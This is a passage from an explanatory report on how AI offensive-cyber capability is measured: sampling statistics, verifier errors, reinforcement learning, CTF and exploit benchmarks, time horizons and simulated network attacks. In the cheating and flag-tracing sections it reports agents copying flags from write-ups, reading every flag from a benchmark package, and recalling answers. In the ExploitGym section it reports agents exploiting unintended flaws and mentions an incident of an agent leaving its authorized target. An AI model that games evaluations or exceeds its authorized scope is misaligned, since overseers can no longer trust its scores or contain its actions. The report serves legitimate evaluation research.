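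This works only when *k* is no larger than *n*. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that for larger *k* the data are compatible with a range of answers, and that testing more tasks with the same number of attempts per task doesn't remove the uncertainty. If a model solves a task once in a thousand attempts on average, it will fail ten times in a row 99 percent of the time, so the task will usually look impossible. But the model has a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once in a thousand attempts. So a developer that gives a model ten attempts at each dangerous task and sees only failures has learned little about how the model would do with a thousand, unless it assumes something about how difficulty varies across tasks.

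### Searching with no check or a poor one

Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of being right on each attempt and produces 100 answers, but nobody can tell which are right. There is an 87 percent chance that at least one is right, yet picking an answer at random is no more likely to succeed than making a single attempt.

One way around this is to choose the most common answer, but that works only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. When Brown and colleagues increased the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 per problem on a set of maths problems, the share of problems with at least one right answer (the coverage) rose from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. When they instead picked one answer per problem without a key, by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the share they got right rose at most from 40.5 to 41.4 percent. *When More Sampling Hurts*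 (2026) explains that coverage can keep rising as long as the model can produce new right answers, whereas voting can do no better than the share of problems on which the most common answer is right.

A check that makes mistakes falls in between. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also accepts 5 percent of wrong ones. If a model makes 1,000 attempts and 2 percent are right, the check accepts all 20 right answers and 49 of the 980 wrong ones. Only 20 of the 69 accepted answers, or about 29 percent, are right.

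More attempts don't solve this problem. Iyengar derives the chance of ending up with a right answer when a person picks at random from the accepted ones. Let *t* be the chance that the check accepts a right answer and *f* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A single attempt is then both right and accepted with probability *a* = *tp*, and accepted at all with probability *s* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*). After *k* attempts, the chance of success is

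(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ)

The right-hand factor is the chance that the check has accepted at least one answer, which approaches 1 as the number of attempts grows. The fraction *a*/*s* is the share of accepted answers that are real, and it does not depend on *k*. In the example above, even a million attempts would leave the chance of success at 29 percent.

This ceiling depends on how rare success is. The table shows what percentage of accepted answers are correct when the check never rejects a correct answer.

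| Success rate per attempt | Check accepts 5% of failures | Check accepts 0.5% | Check accepts 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 2% | 29% | 80% | 98% |
| 0.2% | 4% | 29% | 80% |

If success becomes ten times rarer, the check has to be about ten times stricter to keep the same ceiling. A check that is good enough for easy tasks can therefore be almost useless for hard ones, which need the most attempts. A flag comparison almost entirely avoids this problem, because a wrong guess is very unlikely to match a long secret string. AddressSanitizer is similarly reliable for memory errors, but no tool is comparably reliable for vulnerabilities that depend on what a program's owner intended.

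Asking several imperfect judges doesn't always help either, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that when language models judged answers to maths problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges. A majority vote lowers the ceiling if it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. For example, voting might raise the acceptance of right answers from 80 to 90 percent but double the acceptance of wrong answers from 5 to 10 percent. At a 2 percent success rate, the share of accepted answers that are right would then fall from 25 to 16 percent. Real judges met the condition for a lower ceiling on one of the two benchmarks in this comparison.

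### Training on the results

Searching doesn't change the model, so the next task takes just as much searching. A developer can instead use the check's results to train the model, without anyone having to write or grade solutions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts a task, an automatic check scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely.

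Consider a word problem whose answer is 42. The model writes eight solutions, two of which end in 42. These receive a reward of 1 and the other six receive 0. A common method then compares each reward with the rest of the group, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. It subtracts the group's average reward, r̄, and divides by the standard deviation, σ, which measures how much the rewards vary:

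Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

The result, Aᵢ, is the normalized advantage of attempt *i*. In practice, the method adds a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero. The average reward here is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The training program makes the two successful solutions more likely and the six failures less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

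A result has a stronger effect on training when it is rare. If only one of the eight solutions had been right, its advantage would have been about +2.65. If seven had been right, each success would have received only about +0.38 and the single failure about −2.65. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

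The pass@k formula shows how often this problem arises. At a 2 percent success rate, a group of eight attempts contains no success 85 percent of the time. At 0.1 percent, the figure is more than 99 percent. This kind of training therefore works best on tasks the model already solves sometimes, and teaches it almost nothing on tasks far beyond its ability. Security tasks that require many correct steps in a row are especially prone to this problem.

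A single pass or fail also doesn't show which steps were responsible. A successful solution may include a pointless detour, and the basic method reinforces it along with the other steps. Over many attempts, useful steps should appear more often in successes than in failures, so the effect of detours tends to average out. This is one reason the method needs many attempts, and why checks that are fast and use few resources matter so much.

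Mistakes in the check do more damage in training than in search. If the check accepts one of the six failed solutions, that solution gets the same positive advantage as the two real successes, and the model learns to produce more like it. If 2 percent of attempts succeed and the check accepts 5 percent of failures, about 71 percent of the attempts that training reinforces would be wrong. A model can also learn to satisfy the check without doing the intended task, which is called reward hacking.

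*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes these difficulties in security training. The developers used reinforcement learning on known bugs in real software, where the model had to produce an input that triggered a particular bug. They chose this kind of task partly because tens of thousands of confirmed bugs were available, far more than for any other security task. Large programs can crash in dozens of ways, so a crash alone did not prove that the model had triggered the right bug. The developers found that an existing check, which compared the faulty program with its patched version, sometimes rejected correct answers because the patch was incomplete. Unrelated changes between the two versions could also affect the result. Language models were also unreliable judges because they could give different verdicts on the same answer. The developers concluded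 that a check used for training has to be accurate and consistent, and use little compute.

### CTF puzzles as training material

Flags can also help developers train models by imitation. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned 658 published CTF puzzles into working environments and had language models attempt them. They kept 486 attempts that captured the flag and trained other models to imitate them. They used the flags to select examples, not to reward the models during training, so this was not reinforcement learning, which they name as a next step.

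The largest of the three trained models, with 32 billion parameters, improved its average score on InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench from 20.3 to 31.9 percent, a gain of 11.6 percentage points. The two smaller models gained 4.7 and 7.1 points. The average counts every puzzle equally, and more than half of the additional puzzles the largest model solved came from InterCode-CTF, which uses high school puzzles. Its score rose from 60.0 to 83.5 percent on InterCode-CTF and from 5.0 to 17.5 percent on Cybench.

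An earlier project trained models of the same sizes on 9,464 synthetic attempts, made without running the puzzles. Its largest model averaged 33.4 percent, only slightly more than Zhuo and colleagues achieved with about a twentieth as many examples. This suggests that a reliable check can make up for a shortage of data, although the projects also differed in their puzzles and the models that produced the examples.

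These scores are far below those of leading models in 2026. The more lasting result is that a few hundred verified examples clearly improved a model that anyone can download. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that their approach makes it easier to train capable security agents and that people could misuse it. They still planned to release their code, arguing that open research with safeguards will ultimately strengthen defence.

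### Whether training adds new abilities

Reinforcement learning clearly raises the success rate of a single attempt. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets a model solve problems that it could not solve before. If it does, continued training could keep extending what models can do. If it only makes existing abilities more reliable, the model is limited by what it learned earlier, and someone could get the same solutions from the model without reinforcement learning by making enough attempts.

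Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after this kind of training on maths, programming and visual problems, allowing up to hundreds of attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them when given enough attempts. On one maths benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

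For example, suppose a model solves one problem in 10 percent of attempts and another in 1 percent. Training raises the first rate to 90 percent but reduces the second to zero, because the model now always uses the approach that worked on the first problem. Its average success rate per attempt rises from 5.5 to 45 percent. But with 256 attempts per problem, the original model would solve both problems about 92 percent of the time, while the trained model would still never solve the second.

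With so many attempts, some right answers could be lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved in one maths set. The original model solved 25 of these, and for 24 it produced at least one solution with valid reasoning. They also found that the original models already assigned a reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. They concluded that this training had made good reasoning more frequent without creating new kinds. Imitating a stronger model, by contrast, could add new reasoning patterns.

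Later work gives some support to this view. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that without outside help, this kind of training mostly shifts probability among solutions the model can already produce. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed what models wrote more than how they internally represented arithmetic errors. That result covers only arithmetic, and a model could presumably gain abilities without this representation changing.

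Others think that Yue and colleagues measured a side effect of training for too long. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that solves a problem once in eight attempts would almost certainly solve it within 256. More training on that problem can't noticeably raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's solutions less varied and so reduce its chances on other problems. In one experiment, increasing training from 5 to 20 passes through the problems raised the single-attempt score only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

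Yuan and colleagues also followed individual problems and found that some the model had failed 256 times became solvable during training. A larger number that had been solvable no longer were, so the total hid the gains. When the team trained the model only on problems where it had no successes yet, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. A model can learn from a group of attempts that all fail if each failure counts as −1 and rewards aren't compared with the group average. Eight failures can then steer it away from eight wrong answers, whereas with that comparison they would teach it nothing.

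Cai and colleagues found problems near the limit of a model's ability that it could not solve, showed it a small number of worked solutions, and then went back to reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The new ideas behind this gain may have come from the worked solutions, which would fit Yue and colleagues' claim that imitation can add abilities. The result therefore doesn't settle what reinforcement learning can do alone.

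Another argument for new abilities, made in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), is that training on simple sub-tasks lets a model build complex solutions it could not produce before. The arithmetic makes this plausible. A model that gets each of ten steps right 60 percent of the time completes all ten in 0.6 percent of attempts. At 90 percent per step, it completes them in 35 percent. No single step is new, but the model now often completes a task it almost always failed before. If the task had 50 steps, the original model would need more than a hundred billion attempts on average, so saying it could already do the task would mean very little.

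Agents test this argument better than maths problems do, because their work takes many dependent steps. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave a model a search tool and three sets of 100 problems. In one set, the model needed the result of its first search to know what to search for next. With 64 attempts per problem, the original model solved 77 of these and the trained model solved 81. On maths problems, which the training did not include, both solved 84.

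Chance could easily explain the difference of four. After training, the model solved five new problems and failed one it had solved before, and a model with a 1 percent success rate on a problem would fail all 64 attempts about half the time. The comparison with imitation is more convincing. A third model, which learned from expert examples of the same training problems, solved only 73. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine problems that the imitation model missed, and missed only one that the imitation model solved. Zhai and colleagues conclude that learning from its own attempts helped the model more than copying an expert's. Given this result, imitation could also have reduced the number of puzzles that CTF-Dojo's models could solve with many attempts. CTF-Dojo reports only single-attempt success, which imitation raised.

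Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on agents in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*. On tasks such as programming, database queries and a simple game, trained agents stayed ahead of the original models as the number of attempts increased. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite for single answers. The trained agents' advantage shrank, and sometimes reversed, when agents could take only a few turns per attempt.

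To find out why, the team put both versions of a small model in the same situations and compared their next actions. The trained version chose the better action in only 46.8 percent of the programming situations and 42.8 percent of the game situations. But when the researchers inserted a wrong action, it chose the better response about two thirds of the time. In the programming task, it went on to succeed in 38.5 percent of these cases, compared with 22.9 percent for the original. GPT-4 was very bad at recovering from errors in the CTF tests of 2023. This skill is of little use when a mistake can't be undone, as Zhu and colleagues warn about financial and database work.

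The disagreement is partly about what counts as an ability. Zhu and colleagues found that the original model gave each of the trained agent's actions a fairly high probability, but was very unlikely to produce the whole sequence. This could be called an old ability made reliable or a new ability to carry out a plan. The results so far suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning adds little to the range of single-answer problems a model can solve, but more to the range of long tasks it can complete. None of these experiments used security tasks, but CTF puzzles and real attacks are much more like the agent tasks than the maths questions.

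Which description is right may not matter much for judging risk. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on some exploit from 0.1 to 10 percent. With a reliable check and a target that allows retries, the expected number of attempts needed to succeed falls from 1,000 to 10, which makes the attack less expensive. If there is only one chance, success becomes a hundred times more likely. Neither calculation depends on whether the model already had the ability before training.

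## What a captured flag proves about skill

All these success rates depend on what counts as a success, and a flag check returns 1 for the correct flag no matter how the agent got it. Suppose a puzzle has a server with a flawed login, and the flag is in a file that only the administrator can open. An agent can exploit the login, as the puzzle's author intended. It can also find a copy of the flag that the organizers left in the starter files by mistake, remember the flag from a solution in its training data, or look that solution up on the web. Very rarely, it might guess the flag.

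How an agent captured a flag matters when people use its score to predict what it could do elsewhere. An agent that relied on a published solution, or on a copy of the flag left in the challenge's starter files, would fail against a company's server, where neither exists.

### Remembered and looked-up answers

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test questions or their answers. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) distinguish it from finding an existing solution during the test, which they call cheating. Both can occur with NYU CTF Bench, because its puzzles date from 2017 to 2023 and many have public write-ups.

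To measure cheating, the team added web search to an existing scaffold, D-CIPHER, and ran it on 180 of the benchmark's puzzles. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with three attempts per puzzle. With search, the success rate rose from 12.59 to 24.07 percent, or from 68 solves to 130 across the three models. The logs contained 71 cases of cheating, and in 63 of them the agent copied the flag directly. One agent installed the benchmark's own software package, which contains every flag, and read the answer from it. Cheating could therefore account for the whole gain of 62 solves, although the agents might have solved some of those puzzles without cheating. Human players also search the web during contests, but normally no solutions have been published yet.

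Contamination is harder to measure because recalling an answer from training leaves no web request in the logs. Lee and colleagues compared the agents' performance on the old puzzles with their performance on puzzles from five live contests in 2025, which had no published solutions yet. Across the three models and two scaffolds, the agents solved an average of 14.4 percent of the old puzzles and 6.3 percent of the live ones.

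Some of this gap may come from a difference in difficulty. CTFtime's contest ratings suggest that the two sets were about equally hard, but the ratings apply to whole contests and are a weak guide to single puzzles. The team therefore calls its evidence for contamination suggestive. Whatever raised the scores on old puzzles did not change the order in which the three models ranked.

In another test, the researchers told two of the models to ignore anything they already knew about a puzzle and rely on their own reasoning. Solves fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. The researchers attribute much of the original success to recall. But an instruction can't erase what a model has memorized, and this one may also have reduced the models' use of ordinary security knowledge, so the effect of recall could be larger or smaller than the drop.

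Recall remains a problem with the newest models. *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*, by the security company Endor Labs, excludes 63 of the model's solutions because the model had recalled the published fix from training. These were secure programming tasks, not CTF puzzles, but published fixes pose the same problem for testers as published CTF write-ups.

### Tracing where flags came from

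An agent's scaffold can keep a trace, a full record of the agent's actions and their results. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) used traces to find the source of each flag. Their system, CTF-ABACUS, audited 1,435 attempts by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The 240 puzzles came from InterCode-CTF, Cybench, the small benchmark CTFTiny, and the training site Hack The Box.

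The system orders the steps of each attempt and labels each with a phase of a penetration test, such as reconnaissance or exploitation. It then looks for the first step that exploited the target and the first place the flag appeared. A flag counts as verified if it came from the target after an exploit. Finding the flag in the trace is mechanical, but recognizing an exploit takes judgement, so two language models from different developers, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each assessed every attempt. People reviewed all 127 cases in which the flag first appeared in the agent's own reasoning.

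The agents recovered 1,056 flags, 72.9 percent of them through an exploit. For another 10.9 percent, human reviewers confirmed that the agent had worked out the flag by reasoning, without a visible exploit. Of the remaining 171 flags (16.2 percent), 151 were exposed, meaning that the agent read them from the test environment without a demonstrated exploit, and only 17 involved recall or a web search. Most of these shortcuts therefore came from the way people had built or packaged the puzzles. Exposed flags are easier to fix than recall, because testers can't withdraw a write-up that models have already learned from.

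The verified share ranged from 62 percent on Cybench to 87 percent on CTFTiny. Counting only verified flags lowered every model's score by between 17.4 and 22.6 percentage points. It also changed the rankings, with a correlation of 0.60 between the old and new orders, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The corrections differed by only about five points at most, so any models that swapped places must have had similar scores originally. On the Hack The Box puzzles alone, the correlation was −0.06, so the ordinary ranking was almost unrelated to the verified one. Small leads on a CTF leaderboard are therefore poor evidence that one model is better than another.

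Counting only verified flags is too strict for some puzzles, because it gives no credit for flags an agent worked out by reasoning. A model that decodes a line of ROT13 without running a program has still solved the puzzle. About 84 percent of flags have support when these are included.

An unverified flag also doesn't prove that the agent couldn't carry out the exploit. Once an agent has found the answer, it has no reason to keep working, so its trace may not show everything it could have done. In 40.3 percent of the 196 puzzles where at least one model recovered the flag, some of the recovered flags were verified and others were not, so at least one current model could carry out the exploit. Only five puzzles exposed the flag to all six models.

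The median model recovered a flag in only 36 percent of its Cybench attempts, a low figure that may partly reflect technical faults. GPT-5.5, one of the same six models, had solved 94.1 percent in tests by Kassianik and colleagues, with a lower spending cap. The scaffolds differed, but some of the targets also seem to have been unreachable. In one Cybench attempt, Claude Opus 4.8 could not connect to the server, so it searched for the organizers' public write-up and found the flag there. On an InterCode-CTF puzzle, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to download the program it needed, called the puzzle well known, and produced the correct flag without running anything. Someone who checked only the flags in these two attempts would miss both the broken test and the shortcut.

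In the traces, agents spent 52 percent of their steps on reconnaissance, such as finding out what services a target runs. They spent 19 percent on analysing vulnerabilities and 15 percent on exploiting them. Much of a CTF score therefore reflects how well an agent explores an unfamiliar system. Agents used the widest range of techniques on Cybench, where they recovered the fewest flags, so trying many techniques was not a sign of success.

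### What a trace can't show

CTF-ABACUS has no official solutions to compare with the traces, so its verdicts are inferences. Security researchers judged a sample of 92 cases without seeing the system's answers. They agreed with 93.5 percent of its verdicts that an exploit took place, but with only 86.7 percent of its verdicts that a flag came from the target without an exploit. So some of the flags it classed as shortcuts were probably genuine solves.

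On easy puzzles, even a person may be unable to tell whether a solver did the intended analysis or found a flag that someone forgot to hide. Searching a program for readable text might be either. Milner and colleagues tried a simpler test that looked for keywords in the command that produced the flag. It marked 28.2 percent of verified flags and 29.0 percent of unsupported ones as suspect, so it was useless for separating them.

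Memory is a more serious gap because a model may recall a published solution step by step and carry it out on the target, leaving the same trace as a model that worked the solution out. CTF-ABACUS can detect a remembered flag but not a remembered method, so its low count for recall is compatible with the large difference between old and live puzzles in *CTFusion*. A remembered method is still dangerous if the target has the same flaw, but it is weaker evidence that the model could exploit a new one.

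Shortcuts can also affect training. CTF-Dojo selected its training examples only by whether they contained the correct flag, and Milner and colleagues point out that nobody checked how the agents had found it. Models trained on such examples may learn to look for exposed answers.

None of these corrections is large enough to explain the progress since 2024. Even if only 62 percent of its flags were genuine, a model that captured every flag in Cybench would have solved 62 percent of the tasks properly. The best unguided model of 2024 solved 17.5 percent, before any correction for shortcuts.

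### A flag that requires an exploit

A benchmark can also block many shortcuts in advance. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) has 898 tasks built around real vulnerabilities in older versions of software: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript) and 193 in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must develop an exploit that runs code with unauthorized privileges.

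Each test environment generates its own flag and stores it where only code with those privileges can read it. No write-up can contain this flag, and the starter files don't include it. After a correct submission, a language model judge reads the trace to check whether the agent used the vulnerability it was given. The design doesn't guarantee that an agent will stay within its authorized target, as an incident during an ExploitGym run later showed.

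In the main tests, the models had two hours per task and ran with their developers' safeguards switched off. The target software also ran without its standard protections, which limit what an attacker can do with a flaw by, for example, placing data at unpredictable locations in memory or isolating one part of a program from the rest. The researchers then turned the protections on and had each model repeat the tasks it had solved.

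| Model | Flags captured | Solved with the intended flaw | Solved again with protections on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

Mythos Preview captured 69 flags without using the intended flaw, and GPT-5.5 captured 90. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw close to the one it was studying. Occasionally it decided that the given flaw was unusable and searched the software for others. An unverified flag in CTF-ABACUS often means that the agent did less than the task required, but in ExploitGym it can mean that the agent did more. Wang and colleagues leave these flags out of the main score to compare models on the same flaws, and because an agent may already know about other flaws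 in old software. The flag count is a better measure of how often an agent can break in.

The judges did well in a small check against human experts. On 58 attempts, a judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts every time, and one based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed 56 times. Both times it was wrong, the Claude judge gave credit for exploiting an unrelated flaw. Only a Claude judge scored the runs of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, so their totals may be slightly too high.

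In other ways, the scores understate the models' skill. Mythos Preview solved 17.5 percent of the 898 tasks, but some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, and nobody knows how many. Each model also had only one attempt per task. When the researchers extended the limit to six hours, Mythos Preview kept solving tasks throughout, while Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour. Across all the models and both time limits, agents solved 239 different tasks.

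The standard protections removed far more successes than the check for the intended flaw did. With them on, Mythos Preview repeated 29 percent of its solves and GPT-5.5 repeated 18 percent. Some of the drop may be due to chance, because an agent that succeeds once can fail the next time under the same conditions. But the drop is so large that a score obtained without protections is a poor guide to what a model can do against well-maintained software.

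The gap between the two leading models was also wider on the stricter tests. Mythos Preview captured only 8 percent more flags than GPT-5.5, but it solved 31 percent more tasks using the intended flaw and more than twice as many with protections on. GPT-5.5 still did better on the Linux kernel, solving 22 tasks to Mythos Preview's 12. Epoch AI found that older, nearly saturated benchmarks had hidden much of Mythos Preview's lead in exploit development.

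### Newer models and newer vulnerabilities

A test can avoid relying on a model's judgement by checking an exploit in stages. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on ExploitBench, a benchmark from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. The benchmark covers 41 V8 vulnerabilities, with protections on. Software checks for 16 separate abilities, from triggering the flaw to taking full control of the V8 process. It repeats the harder checks with memory arranged differently each time, so an exploit that depends on a fixed memory location fails.

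Mythos Preview gained full control using 21 of the 41 vulnerabilities. The only other model to gain full control did so with two, using its developer's own scaffold. For one vulnerability, Mythos Preview built a more reliable exploit than any that was publicly known. One of ExploitBench's creators had privately discussed the same approach and rejected it as too complex. Mythos Preview is therefore unlikely to have recalled that exploit, though this is weaker evidence about the other 20.

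Another way to limit recall is to use flaws that became public after the models' training data ends. Cheng and colleagues did this with smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. They chose 12 contracts whose exploits became public after January 1, 2026, and gave each model eight attempts at each contract. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12, taking $35 million in simulated money, about 75 percent more than the next best model. Since one or two valuable contracts can make up most of the total, the number of contracts exploited is a better measure of skill.

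ExploitBench soon became too easy as well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 percent, compared with 78.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the models might have seen these older vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws dating from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0 percent on the new version, while Sol scored 5.5 percent, or 11.5 percent with looser limits on attempt length.

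The drop from 100 to 39 percent may not be due to contamination alone, because the new test also requires exploits that work against official releases of Chrome, and some of its flaws may not allow full control. The 39 percent is therefore better evidence of Astra's ability to exploit recent flaws than of how much its older score depended on memorization. During the test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities.

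Scores on ExploitGym have risen too. OpenAI lists 42.4 percent for Astra, 30.3 percent for Sol and 30.4 percent for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, all with safeguards off. The comparison is approximate because OpenAI removed the six-hour time limit for its own models, although it says this made little difference. Anthropic used a version with 869 tasks and had each model judge whether its own exploits used the intended flaw. Lenient judging could raise that score, but a model would still have to capture the protected flag.

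Models are also less able to rely on published answers in Irregular's FrontierCyber. Irregular reports that Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones. Sol had solved 14, 15 and 17 percent, respectively.

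## How performance changes in longer attacks and defended networks

Exploiting one flaw is usually only part of an attack. An intruder who wants control of a company's network also has to find out what is on it, move between machines and avoid notice, possibly for days. Some researchers estimate how long a task can be before a model starts to fail. Others build simulated networks in which each step depends on earlier ones.

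### Measuring tasks in human time

A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model completes at a given success rate. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses the measure for software engineering, and security researchers now use it too. Testers give the model tasks of very different lengths and estimate how long each would take an expert. They then fit a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as expert time rises, and find the length at which the curve crosses the chosen rate, usually 50 or 80 percent.

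A common choice is the logistic curve. If *h* is the 50 percent horizon, the chance of completing a task that takes an expert time *t* is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the result is one half. To get the 80 percent horizon, divide *h* by 4 to the power 1/*b*. If *b* is 1, a model with a 50 percent horizon of two hours has an 80 percent horizon of 30 minutes. If *b* is 0.6, its 80 percent horizon is about 12 minutes. Horizons at different success rates are therefore not comparable. They also describe how hard a task is for people, and a model may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes.

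AISI estimates horizons with its narrow suite, a set of self-contained exercises in skills such as reverse engineering and attacking websites. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the full suite has 96 tasks, ranging from ones that suit a data analyst to ones that usually call for ten years' experience in security. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which are the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. Under these conditions, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

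In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, which multiplies it by 2.8 in a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time, counting from late 2024, was 4.7 months, which multiplies the horizon by 5.9 in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

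AISI could not measure the jump precisely either, because only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. Locating a horizon on a curve requires some failures, so these results show that the horizon is long but not how long it is. Without the token limit, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The limit makes the calculation possible, but it also means that the published horizons understate what the models can do.

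The estimated doubling time of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. This check doesn't test for errors in the human completion times. If experts had overestimated the time for every task by the same factor, the horizons would be too long but the doubling time would be unaffected. An error confined to the long tasks would change the doubling time, and AISI has few timings of experts on those tasks. METR's results on software tasks are somewhat reassuring because they imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period.

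### Other estimates of the trend

In June 2025, Peters combined five benchmarks and found that the best models had a 50 percent horizon of 6 minutes, doubling roughly every 5 months (*extending cyber task horizons*, 2025). Lyptus Research, an AI safety group, used the same approach in 2026 with help from ten security professionals. It found that the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. With two million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50 percent horizons of about three hours.

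A rise from 6 minutes to 3 hours is almost five doublings, and only about eight months separate Peters's June estimate from the release of those two models. At Lyptus's own rate, the horizon should have grown less than threefold in that time. Most of the difference must therefore come from changes in the tasks, the human timings or the test set-up. A single horizon estimate depends heavily on such choices, but the recent estimates of doubling time agree fairly well, all falling between four and six months.

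Measured performance depends partly on the token budget. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the Lyptus study, reports that rerunning GPT-5.3 Codex's failures with ten million tokens raised its time horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. On Lyptus's trend, that is as much as ten months of progress. Some of the gain may have come from having a second try, because only the failed tasks got one.

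Epoch AI's index of about fifteen benchmarks put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of trend and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. The index includes AISI's puzzles and simulated networks, so it is not fully independent of AISI's findings. According to Epoch AI, some people saw no difference between the two models because testers had used two versions of Mythos Preview, and the earlier one was about as good at security as GPT-5.5.

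### Two simulated attacks

AISI built two such simulated networks, or cyber ranges. In "The Last Ones", taking over a company network takes 32 steps across about 20 machines. In "Cooling Tower", attacking an industrial control system takes 7 steps.

AISI's paper on the ranges, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. On the corporate range, the average number of steps completed with ten million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. The best single run, which was allowed more tokens, reached 22 steps. On the industrial range, the newest models averaged fewer than 2 of the 7 steps.

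The paper estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete the corporate range, and about 6 hours to complete 22 of its steps. If those were the first 22 steps in the chain, the expert would need an average of about 16 minutes for each, and 48 minutes for each of the remaining ten. A count of steps can therefore make a partial attack look closer to completion than it is. AISI gave a higher estimate of 20 hours for the whole range in April 2026 and repeated it in July.

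Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the corporate range, in 3 of 10 attempts that April. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview finished the corporate range in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished the corporate range in 3 of 10 attempts.

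With only ten attempts, the newer checkpoint would come out at least this far ahead on the corporate range almost one time in five even if the two were equally good. The industrial result makes a real improvement more likely. The earlier checkpoint got stuck on the ordinary office computers in that range, so its failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

The corporate range is less informative for models released since then. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed it in AISI's tests, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long scenarios from Irregular, still separates the leading models. Epoch AI lists success rates on it of 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview, 36.7 percent for Mythos 5 and zero for the older Gemini 3 Pro. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59 percent of the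 time, compared with 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

### Larger budgets and lost agents

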